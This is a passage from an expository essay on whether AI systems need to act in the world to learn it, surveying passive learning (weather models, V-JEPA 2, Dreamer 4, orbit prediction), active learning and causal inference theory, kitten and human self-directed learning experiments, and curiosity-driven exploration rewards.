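His most relevant example is the results section of a scientific paper, which resembles Byrnes's blank in a journal article. A model that could predict the results from the description of the method would be predicting something the researchers didn't know when they began. News reports are similar, since they describe events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

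Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's claim that this task is harder than "being an actual human". They argued that people also face tasks they could always do better, so the demands of human life exceed human ability too. They also argued that the lowest loss possible in theory doesn't show how low a particular network's loss will get. They mostly accepted the weaker claim that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes the human level, and only that claim matters here.

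How strongly it rewards that improvement is another matter. Suppose that one token in 100,000 reports an experimental result that specialists couldn't have guessed, and that a better understanding of nature would save five bits on each of those tokens. The average loss would fall by only 0.00005 bits per token. A developer would hardly notice this beside the gains from better grammar or better knowledge of surnames. A model can also find many results without understanding them, because the abstract of a paper usually gives the main result before the results section does. So the reward exists, but ordinary text may be an inefficient way to teach a model to predict experiments. (Whether text can teach a model about cause and effect at all is a separate question.)

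### Weather forecasts

The rewards are much more direct in weather forecasting, because every target is a physical quantity such as temperature or wind speed. Weather forecasting is also a good test of passive learning, since forecasters can't run controlled experiments on the global atmosphere.

For decades the best weather forecasts came from programs that solve physical equations for air, heat and moisture. Learned models leave out the equations and find patterns in past weather. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of global weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It could forecast ten days ahead by feeding its predictions back in as input. It beat the main single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 test measures covering different quantities, heights and forecast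 lengths.

The European Centre began running its own learned model, AIFS, as part of its regular service in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures. In July 2025 it added a version that produces many forecasts at once to estimate probabilities. The Centre kept its physics-based system running alongside both.

This is probably the clearest case of passive learners predicting an important part of the world better than the best hand-designed methods. But the historical records these models learn from combine measurements with the output of a physics-based model, which fills in places and times where nobody measured anything. The learned models also usually start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that physics-based software helped to produce. They therefore benefit from equations that scientists had already discovered,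 even though they never had to act themselves.

### Learning from video

A weather model only has to predict what will happen if nobody interferes, but a robot has to predict what will happen if it moves its arm, and ordinary video doesn't record motor commands. Two systems from 2025 show how much a model can learn from video alone and how much it needs from recordings that include actions.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid parts of each clip, and the model had to predict the hidden parts from the rest. It predicted a compressed description that a network had learned to produce, rather than every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

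With a small network trained on top, the model guessed what people in kitchen videos would do, such as wash the sink, one second before they began. Its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

At this stage the model had no way to take a robot's commands into account. Assran and colleagues kept the video model fixed and trained a second network to predict how the scene would change after a given movement of a robot arm. They trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating the arm by remote control. The recordings included both successes and failures, with no labels to distinguish them. To control a robot, the researchers gave the system a picture of the goal. The system searched for movements whose predicted result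 was closest to that picture, carried out the first movement, observed the scene again and made a new plan.

The researchers tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm always reached the right position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up a cup and put it somewhere else in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, a system that learned by imitating more than a million robot recordings. But the researchers had to give V-JEPA 2 pictures of the intermediate steps, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

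The robot recordings made up less than 0.01% of the total hours, but the share of hours doesn't measure how much of the skill came from each source. Cosmos, another model, had trained on 20 million hours of video before the researchers adapted it to the same robot recordings. It failed every attempt to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, although it was so slow that they could have it evaluate only a tenth as many movements in each round of its search. Besides the quantity of video, the method and the computing budget evidently matter a lot.

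Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) measured the contribution of action data more directly in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build with them, with every key press and mouse movement recorded. The researchers trained several versions of the world model on all the video but gave some versions the actions for only part of it. They then tested how accurately each version predicted the next frames when given the player's actions.

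Training a model on all the available actions made its predictions more accurate than training it on none. Ten hours of actions gave 53% of that improvement on a measure of pixel error and 75% on a measure of visual structure. A hundred hours, about 4% of the action data, gave 85% and 100%. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a model without actions has to allow for everything the player might do next, and that the actions narrow this range.

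The researchers also withheld all the action data for two regions of the game that look very different from the rest, a lava-filled underworld and a place with black towers. For these regions, the model had only video to train on, yet it still reached 76% and 80% on the two measures. An earlier version that had not trained on any video of the underworld did poorly there. So the model could apply what it had learned about key presses elsewhere to a region without action data, provided it had trained on enough video of that region.

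In another test, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside the world model, as if it were the game. The player could choose any actions, including ones that didn't follow the recordings. The model predicted the consequences well enough for the player to complete 14 tasks. Only 5 succeeded in the best earlier model, which often filled in large structures that the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4 could still take only the last 9.6 seconds into account, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

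Hafner and colleagues then used the world model to train an agent to find diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. This agent used all the recorded actions, so the result for a hundred hours doesn't apply to it. It first learned to imitate the players and then practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without playing the real game during training. In 1,000 test games, it found diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, a tool needed to mine them, in 29%. The best imitation-only agent in the comparison, which started from a large pretrained model, made the pickaxe in 11%.

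Practice inside a world model is agentic learning in one sense, because the agent chooses what to try next. But this practice brings in no new observations. Everything the agent found out about Minecraft came from the recordings, and it used practice to work out what followed from them. For both Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2, people chose all the actions in the labelled data. The two studies show that a system needs some data about the consequences of actions to predict those consequences, but that someone else can supply this data.

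### Good predictions without the law behind them

The weather and video models predict well, but we can't tell from that whether they have learned the laws behind what they predict. Kepler could predict where planets would go, and Newton later found the law of gravity, which explains their movements and also applies to other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained only to predict planets' positions would also learn that law.

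They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly on solar systems it hadn't seen, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

A network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to predict forces. This one was given the true force for 1% of the observations in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues next gave it data from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Five groups of systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine involving a single mass. The same search recovered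 the right law every time when they applied it to the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

A fair objection is that the orbits contained little information about the planets' masses. A planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. The researchers partly addressed this by training another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and giving it two true values from each system it had to complete. Within any one system the masses don't change, so the network only had to account for distance, but it still got the law wrong.

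Similar experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. When researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal next moves on its faulty board were the same as on the real one. The network had originally been trained to predict the next move, which required only part of the board. In the same way, a collection of shortcuts can be enough to predict orbits, and training doesn't penalise a network for lacking a general law.

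Learning to predict moves had still taught the networks something useful. Vafa and colleagues tested them on whether black or white had more pieces on the board, a question that never came up in the original training. A network of the type used in language models got 96% right if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75% if it had not.

They also tried three leading language models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a list of positions and ten force values, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law was surely in the models' training data. But the test covered only five solar systems, the instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces, and newer models may do better.

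The orbit study is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't automatically bring understanding, but much weaker evidence that a learner must act. The researchers didn't test a network that could choose its own observations, so nobody knows whether one would have found the law. They also mention work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into a network that then recovered his law of gravity from orbital data. Like Newton, that network couldn't move the planets, but the data were sufficient for a learner with the right assumptions.

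### Who did the exploring?

People who think an AI must act can accept nearly all of these results and still reply that the passive learners benefited from other people's exploration. Curious people gathered the data, often by experimenting, and kept what they found interesting, so the data aren't a random sample of the world.

The reply fits Dreamer 4 well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes the accuracy of Dreamer 4's world model partly to a large and diverse collection of human play. The players knew how the game worked, looked for rare materials and used tools in the right order. The same number of hours of random key presses would probably contain no diamonds, so the agent would have had no data from which to learn about them. V-JEPA 2's training data included tutorials in which people demonstrated tasks, and its robot data came from human operators. Language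 models are trained on text that includes what people concluded from centuries of trial and error.

Researchers sometimes select further from videos that already reflect people's choices about what to film. Assran and colleagues filtered their YouTube videos to resemble a few smaller collections that other researchers had put together. A model trained on the filtered videos scored 1.4 percentage points higher on average than one trained on the unfiltered videos. This modest gain measures only a small part of what human choices contributed, because people had also chosen what to film in the unfiltered videos.

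The reply fits the other cases less well. Most of the weather record is plain observation, since satellites and weather stations mostly take measurements on a fixed schedule and nobody had to disturb the atmosphere. People did decide what to measure and where, and earlier experiments taught them the physics that fills the gaps. The simulated orbits involved no exploration at all, because the researchers drew the masses and starting positions at random. The network predicted these orbits extremely well, though it didn't find the law.

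The success of passive learners doesn't prove that exploration is unnecessary. Language models, for example, rely on the work of the people who wrote their training text. But this doesn't prove that the learner itself has to explore. If data from others' exploration is enough for Minecraft, it might be enough for chemistry, provided that chemists have run the right experiments. A more informative test would train the same system on equal amounts of data from skilled explorers, from random actions and from its own choices. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

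A passive learner can also find more in records than the people who made them understood, as Kepler did with Tycho Brahe's. If it reads every published trial, it might notice a pattern that none of the experimenters could see from their own results. It can't learn from a measurement that nobody has made, but it doesn't have to act to get new ones, because people can keep making them and adding them to its library. It does have to wait for them, and it depends on people to choose the measurements that would teach it most.

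## Choosing observations and running experiments

A passive learner relies on measurements that other people chose, and how much it loses by this depends on the problem. Choosing observations well cuts the number needed by a factor of a hundred on some problems and not at all on others. Causal questions, like the one about the fertiliser, raise a further difficulty.

### Ten questions or a thousand examples

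Suppose a rubber seal works only above a certain temperature, and an engineer wants to find this cut-off to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If she can choose which temperatures to test, she can start at 0.5. If the seal holds there, the cut-off must be lower, so she tests 0.25 next. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests that range is 1/1,024 of the scale.

Now suppose she only receives results from tests at random temperatures. Only the nearest result on each side of the cut-off helps her. *Human Active Learning*, by Castro, Kalish and colleagues, puts the error after n examples at about 1/n if the examples are spread roughly evenly, so she needs on the order of 1,000 tests for an error of one thousandth. For an error of one millionth, she would need about 20 chosen tests or a million random ones.

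The engineer needs only ten tests because she can use each result to decide where to test next. If she had to fix all the temperatures in advance, she could do no better than space them evenly, and she would still need about 500. But a colleague who reads her notebook learns the cut-off from the same ten results without testing anything. Someone who already knows the cut-off can teach it with two examples, one just above it and one just below. Examples picked by someone who knows the answer can therefore be better than ones the learner chooses, but there is no such teacher for questions that nobody has answered yet.

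Choosing still helps when some of the results are wrong. The engineer can keep a probability for every possible position of the cut-off and always test the point with half the probability on each side. If one result in ten is wrong, Castro and colleagues' formulas guarantee an average error of 0.001 after about 70 chosen tests, while no method can guarantee it with fewer than about 270 random examples. If four results in ten are wrong, the figures are about 1,500 and 1,450, so choosing no longer has a guaranteed advantage. It has one again if she needs an average error of 0.0001, for which the figures are about 1,950 and 14,500.

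Researchers usually study active learning where raw data are cheap but answers are expensive. A hospital may have a million X-rays but have to pay a radiologist to read each one. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes two ways to learn from fewer answers. A learner can ask the questions that most quickly rule out wrong explanations, as the engineer does. Or it can look for natural groups in the raw data and ask about a few members of each. If the X-rays fall into ten tight groups, a few dozen readings might be enough.

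A language model doesn't need experts, such as radiologists, to label its training data, because the next word is already in the text. Choosing which text to train on might still save computing time. The case for choosing observations is therefore strongest where every answer requires a new measurement, such as a trial on a field or a patient.

### When choosing gains nothing

The engineer's problem is unusually convenient because she can tell from every result which direction to try next. Dasgupta showed in 2005 that a small change to the problem can remove the whole advantage of choosing tests. Suppose an alloy has a useful property only when the share of some additive falls inside a window 0.001 wide, somewhere between 0 and 1. A failed test doesn't show whether the window lies higher or lower, so the learner can do little except try one place after another. This may take about 1,000 tests,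 roughly as many as testing at random.

Once a learner has a single success, it can find each edge of the window in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range where the edge could be. So a learner who reads about one successful alloy can skip nearly all the testing. Many searches for drugs and materials probably resemble this problem, with rare successes and uninformative failures. In these searches, having both a large library and the freedom to choose tests helps more than having either alone. The search is also easy when the window is wide, since a learner will soon hit one that covers a tenth of the scale.

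Choosing which cases to ask about can even mislead a learner. A common strategy is to ask only about cases where the learner is unsure. If it is confidently wrong about some group of cases, it may never ask about them, so further questions won't correct the mistake. A standard remedy is to give every case some chance of being selected and to give more weight to selected cases that had a low chance, so that a case with a 1 in 20 chance counts 20 times. This slows learning somewhat, because the learner uses some of its questions on cases it thinks it understands.

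### A lock that is hard to learn by watching

For some problems, random examples are so much worse than chosen ones that learning from them appears hopeless. The best-known case is learning *finite automata*, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. An automaton reads a sequence of symbols, moves from state to state by fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. A keypad lock, for example, is an automaton that opens after some sequences of key presses and stays shut after others. The learner wants to predict whether any given sequence will open it.

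In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a method for learning how such a machine works by testing it. The learner can try any sequence on the lock, which is reset before each try. It can also propose a complete description of the lock. A teacher then either confirms the description or gives a sequence for which the description predicts the wrong result.

The method finds which beginnings of a sequence are interchangeable. Suppose pressing 1 and pressing 2 both leave the lock shut. If pressing 7 next opens it after the 1 but not after the 2, the two beginnings must have put the lock in different states. If every continuation tried so far has the same effect after both, the learner provisionally treats them as one state. Each wrong description leads the learner to at least one state it had missed, so a lock with 50 states needs at most 50 descriptions. The number of sequences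 it has to try grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest sequence the teacher supplies. Angluin also showed that the learner can do without the teacher by checking each description against random sequences, if being almost always right is enough.

Two years later, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered a learner that receives only random sequences and their results. They proved that any efficient method that could learn every finite automaton this way, whatever the source of the random sequences, could also solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, such as breaking RSA encryption. This holds even if the method predicts only slightly better than chance.

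In public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a message, so an attacker can produce as many random messages with their encrypted versions as he likes. If he could learn to decrypt from these examples, the code would be useless. Kearns and Valiant showed that finite automata can carry out enough of the decryption that a method for learning them from such examples would also break the code.

The obstacle is computing time. A moderate number of random examples contains enough information to predict the lock well, and a learner with unlimited computing power could check every small automaton against them. So if the cryptographers are right, a learner needs in practice, though not in principle, to choose its observations for the hardest automata.

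It is hard to say how much this matters outside computer science. The theorem is about the worst case, and proteins or economies may be much easier to learn than encrypted messages. Angluin's learner can also reset the system it is studying, whereas nobody can return a country to its starting state and try a different sequence of policies. A passive learner could still learn the lock by running the same method on a complete log of the questions that Angluin's learner asked.

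### Which causes which

With enough random examples, a learner could eventually find the answer in the seal and lock cases, at least if it had unlimited computing power. Some causal questions, such as the one about the fertiliser, can't be answered from any number of random examples. Suppose that, for a very large number of people, researchers record whether each person takes a certain supplement (X) and whether she sleeps well (Y), using 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half the people take the supplement and half sleep well. The two values agree for 90% of people, so 45% have X = Y = 1, 45% have X = Y = 0, and each mixed combination accounts for 5%.

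Perhaps the supplement improves sleep. In that case, half the people take it for unrelated reasons, and each person's sleep then matches her supplement-taking with probability 0.9. But perhaps good sleepers have the energy to bother with supplements, and X matches Y with probability 0.9. Or some third factor, such as income, might affect both. All three accounts can produce exactly the same records. They differ when somebody steps in and sets X to 1:

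| What produces the pattern | Chance of Y = 1 among people observed with X = 1 | Chance of Y = 1 after somebody sets X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| An unrecorded factor causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If Y causes X, giving people supplements doesn't change their sleep, and half of them still sleep well. Researchers write the probability given an observation as P(Y=1 | X=1) and the probability given an intervention as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)).

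A forecaster who considers only the first two accounts, and finds them equally likely, would give a probability of 0.7 that a person told to take the supplement will sleep well. If the supplement works, her average log loss is about 0.64 bits, compared with 0.47 for somebody who knows that it works. If it doesn't, her average loss is about 1.13 bits, compared with 1 for somebody who knows that it doesn't. A million more records would not change her forecast.

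She can get evidence quickly by giving the supplement to ten people picked at random. Each person who sleeps well multiplies the odds that X causes Y by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each person who sleeps badly multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If nine of the ten sleep well, the odds are about 40 to 1 in favour of the supplement. If only five do, they are about 165 to 1 against it. A passive learner that reads the results can update its odds in the same way.

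The general version of this result is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) present in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers which things occur together, such as how well people who take a supplement sleep. Doing covers what would happen if somebody intervened. Imagining covers what would have happened to a particular person if things had gone differently. The theorem is that data from a lower level almost never determine all the answers at a higher one, where "almost never" means that the chance of drawing an exception would be zero if somebody drew a causal system at random.

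The theorem applies to data without added assumptions, but a learner with some causal knowledge can get further. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto for this is "no causes in, no causes out". If a learner knows that people took the supplement before anything could have affected their sleep, it can rule out that Y causes X. If it also knows that no third factor affects both, it can conclude from the records alone that the supplement works. Epidemiologists often have to reason this way, since they can't ethically order people to smoke. But the assumptions may be wrong, and the learner often can't tell from the records alone.

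The same theorem applies one level up, where it limits what experiments can show. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial's results would be the same either way. But in the first case, a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway, while in the second she recovered because of the drug. So a system that can act may also face questions that it can't answer by running more trials like this one.

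### How many experiments it takes

Real problems involve many more than two variables, too many to try every combination. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments researchers need to find all the causal relations among N variables. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, researchers need log₂(N) + 1 experiments in the worst case, or 11 for 1,024 variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, they need N − 1, or 1,023 for the same 1,024 variables. If it can randomise up to 16 at a time, their formula gives 191.

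A numbering scheme shows how so few experiments can be enough. Each of eight variables gets a different three-digit binary number, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises those whose second digit is 1, and the third randomises those whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment sets one of them and leaves the other free to respond. A fourth round, in which no variable is set, shows which variables are connected at all and brings the total to the four that the formula requires. The whole schedule can be completed before the first experiment begins, so it doesn't require an agent.

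An "experiment" here means a whole set of trials, large enough to show reliably which variables respond, so 11 experiments could still involve thousands of measurements. The result also assumes that there are no unrecorded common causes, no bias in which cases enter the sample, and no feedback loops. The last assumption fails in an economy, where prices affect demand and demand affects prices. Somebody also has to decide which variables belong on the list. An adaptive experimenter could add one after a surprising result, which a schedule fixed in advance doesn't allow.

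### Capable agents need world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long, multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This does not prove that an AI must act to learn such a model.

Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a list of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such lists. The length of the longest list is the goal's depth, n. The agent's chance of achieving a goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ = 0.1 means it does at least 90% as well as an ideal agent.

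Richens and colleagues then show how to recover the environment's probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent has to press a red or blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. Its choice shows which outcome is more likely, according to what it has learned. The experimenter raises k from 1 until the agent switches from blue to red. An ideal agent switches at k = 30, and the procedure then estimates the probability as 29.5%.

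If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the lever, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of depth 101 must contain enough information to estimate the probability to within about 0.07. At a depth of 10,001, this margin of error falls to about 0.007. So an agent that can handle very long tasks must have learned a very accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

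Agents that only pursue immediate results are an exception. If all of such an agent's actions have the same chance of producing the result it wants, every choice is optimal, so nobody can infer that chance from its choices. Richens and colleagues used cases like this to prove that nobody can recover even a rough model from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random. For these agents, δ has to be below one half. An agent that knew nothing about the lever could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons and still do at least half as well as an ideal agent, so its success would not be evidence that it had a model.

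This shows that a capable agent must have a world model, but not that a system must be an agent to have one. Every good surgeon knows anatomy, but people can learn anatomy without operating on anyone. The proof also applies regardless of whether the agent learned by choosing its own actions, by following orders or by reading.

The experiment in the same paper illustrates this. Richens and colleagues built an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave their agent records of between 500 and 10,000 steps of entirely random action. The agent made a model from these records and planned with it. At a goal depth of 100, the average error of the probabilities that the researchers recovered from the agent's choices was 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.032 for agents with 10,000. Random actions are interventions, but nobody selected these for their results, so this wasn't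 agentic learning. (Because the agent used an explicit model from the start, the experiment tests the recovery procedure. It doesn't test whether an agent without one would develop it.)

A capable agent can lack some causal knowledge. Suppose two features of the environment, X and Y, change together at every step. To plan well, the agent has to know how likely each combination is after each action, but not whether X affects Y or Y affects X. Richens and colleagues note that almost any set of such probabilities is compatible with both. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt suggests that an agent does need to know which feature affects the other when it has to adapt to changes in the environment itself.

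Richens and colleagues do draw one conclusion that favours acting, which is that agents will need to do some of their learning during long tasks. In many real situations, the world is too complicated or the data are too few for anyone to learn a good enough model in advance, so no agent can be sure of succeeding at such tasks. This view is plausible for agents, but it is less clear what it implies for a system that only makes forecasts, since such a system can report that it is unsure.

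### Learning to experiment from records

A system that has to run its own experiments could still learn how to run them by reading. Lampinen and colleagues' imitation-trained agents did so in a world of five variables, A to E. In all the training recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E ran through D. When the researchers asked for a high value of E, the agents came close to the best possible score. A crude rule, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest E so far, could have achieved part of that score. But the agents' choices matched the best strategy considerably better than they matched any of the simple rules the researchers tried, including rules that used only correlations.

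The expert in these recordings always tried every variable, which wouldn't be practical for a scientist who faces thousands. So in another test, the researchers used ten variables and a signal marking the five that mattered. The expert experimented only on those five, and the agents learned to do the same, even with sets of five that they had never encountered together. But the agents relied on the signal, and scientists usually have to work out for themselves which variables are worth testing.

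Written explanations strongly affected what the agents learned. In a further set of tasks, agents saw coloured shapes on a screen and earned a reward for picking the odd one out. In one version, the rewarded object in the training recordings always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture. No amount of this data could show which feature earned the reward, just as no amount of data could show whether the supplement improves sleep. The researchers also trained some agents to predict an explanation that mentioned only shape, and others to predict one about texture. When different objects later stood out in each feature, the agents tended to pick the one that stood out in the feature their explanations had mentioned.

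Systems that learn from text are an important exception, because text contains statements about causes as well as records of events. A learner that reads "the supplement improves sleep" in a reliable report can prefer that explanation to a rival one, even though the raw figures fit both. This only works if somebody has already found out the cause, and the learner picks up any mistakes the author made.

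Lampinen and colleagues also gave a similar task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The model read four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was one such as colour or shape. It then had to choose experiments and use their results in a case where texture mattered. It did much better than chance only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well on the familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with good help.

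These experiments are small, with few variables, few possible actions and no feedback loops. The recordings, unlike data from the internet, came from experts who behaved almost perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect further training through interaction to make the learned strategies more reliable.

### Kittens in a carousel

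People who think perception depends on action often cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanism moved the other, which couldn't, in the same way, so both saw much the same things. The researchers then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

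A later experiment by Hein and colleagues (1970) makes it less likely that the passengers were simply timid or unwell. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. It later passed the cliff test when it used the eye it had walked with, and failed when it used the other.

Held's group found something similar in people. Volunteers looked at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways. They learned to correct for the shift when they moved the hand themselves, but not when an experimenter moved it for them.

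Other researchers had trouble reproducing some of these findings. Several found no difference between active and passive movement in the prism experiments, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passenger kittens had been paying less attention. When they gave kittens that couldn't walk a view of toy cars racing round a track to hold their attention, the kittens learned to recognise the drop. So did kittens that could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that had a similar amount of light but nothing to hold their attention did not learn to. The toy car result seriously weakens the claim that an animal has to move itself to see depth. But a kitten watching toy cars still decides where to look, so it isn't passive in the way a model trained on fixed video is.

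The experiments also tested specifically whether an animal knew how its own movements change what it sees. An animal needs this knowledge to place its paws, but a passenger gets the pictures without the movements that would normally go with them. V-JEPA 2 was in much the same position after learning from internet video but before training on recordings of a robot arm. Its developers could supply the missing information from other people's recorded commands, which nobody can do for a kitten.

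### People who choose and people who watch

Experiments with people can separate the benefit of seeing well-chosen data from the benefit of choosing it oneself. Castro and colleagues gave 33 students a version of the engineer's problem. The students saw shapes, described as alien eggs, that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs mostly hatched snakes and smooth ones mostly hatched birds. The students had to find the shape at which the eggs changed from mostly snakes to mostly birds. Fourteen students chose which egg to hatch next, thirteen saw random eggs, and six saw eggs that a computer had chosen by an efficient search. Each student examined 45 eggs at each of five error levels, from 0% to 40% misleading results.

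Students who chose their own eggs did better than those who saw random ones when few results were misleading, but the two groups did about equally well when 40% were. Even with no misleading results, the choosers' error halved only about every 22 eggs, whereas a perfect search halves it with every egg. This may be partly because people can't easily tell apart shapes that differ by less than about 0.06 on the scale, which limits how finely they can search.

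The students who saw the computer's choices did as well as the choosers when few results were misleading and better when many were. But almost all of them had noticed that the computer's eggs closed in on the answer, so they guessed a shape close to the latest egg. Castro and colleagues therefore didn't count the result as evidence that the students had learned the boundary from the computer's well-chosen examples.

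Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, made a closer comparison. Some people chose examples to learn a category, and each of the others watched the exact sequence one of the choosers had picked, so both groups had the same data. Performance still depended on whether people had chosen the examples themselves and on how the category was structured. MacDonald and Frank (2016) reproduced the advantage for people who chose. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, argue more generally that learning by choosing differs from passive learning in more than the data.

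One possible explanation is that people who choose are more alert, as with the kittens. Markant and Gureckis suggest another, that people choose examples to test the idea they have in mind. Suppose Ann suspects that the eggs change at 0.3 and hatches several close to that point. Ben, who is watching, suspects 0.6. He soon sees from Ann's eggs that he is wrong, but if he then moves to 0.45 and she has gone on to compare 0.28 with 0.32, she is no longer testing his idea.

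Ben's difficulty comes from considering one idea at a time. If he kept track of every possible cut-off and updated all of them after each egg, he would learn as much from Ann's choices as she does, and so would a machine that did the same. Solomonoff's ideal predictor works this way. Practical systems can only approximate it, so they could share some of the disadvantage humans have when they learn by watching.

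## Curiosity as a training signal

Unlike the students who hatched alien eggs, an AI without a task has nothing specific to look for. An AI whose only reward comes at the end of a long search may never reach it. Designers can give either one a curiosity reward for finding something unfamiliar or hard to predict. Nearly all the evidence on these rewards comes from video games and simulated rooms, and much of it measures how well an agent plays, which doesn't necessarily show how well it has learned to predict its world.

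### The loop, step by step

A curious agent usually has a world model and a policy, which learn together:

1. Predict. The world model takes the current state and the chosen action, and forecasts the next state.
2. Act. The agent carries out the action.
3. Compare. It measures how far the forecast was from what happened.
4. Reward. The larger the error, the larger the reward.
5. Update. Training adjusts the world model to make this error smaller next time, and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to large errors more likely.

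The two updates pull against each other. As the world model learns about one part of the environment, the reward there shrinks, and the policy shifts to parts where the errors are still large. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward as

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action),

which is the log loss of the forecast. The world model learns to lower its log loss, while the policy looks for situations in which that loss is high.

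They tried this in a maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained with only this reward never found it, but agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers also had curious agents play 48 Atari games without rewarding them for points. The better of the two main versions of the agent outscored random play in 75% of the games.

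In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. Losing takes the agent back to a starting screen it can already predict, so it learns to stay alive. But curiosity probably works well here partly because game designers make sure players see new things as they progress. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

### Why noise attracts a curious agent

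Some events are random, and even a perfect forecaster has a positive average loss on them. In the rain example, the best possible forecast still lost 0.72 bits a day. An agent whose reward is its log loss could collect 0.72 bits a day without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem because the extreme case is a screen full of static, where nobody can predict the next pattern of dots and so the reward never runs out.

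Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that has to predict every pixel will always make errors about the leaves, although they don't affect it. Their solution was to predict a summary of each picture that leaves such things out. They trained a network to look at two successive pictures and work out which action the agent had taken in between. The leaves are no help with this, so the network has no reason to represent them. If φ(s′) is the network's summary of the next state and φ̂(s′) is the world model's forecast of that summary, the reward is

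r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where η sets the size of the reward.

The researchers tested this in a maze from the video game Doom, with static covering 40% of the agent's view. Their agent still learned to reach the goal every time. An agent that predicted raw pixels also learned the maze without the static but did much worse with it.

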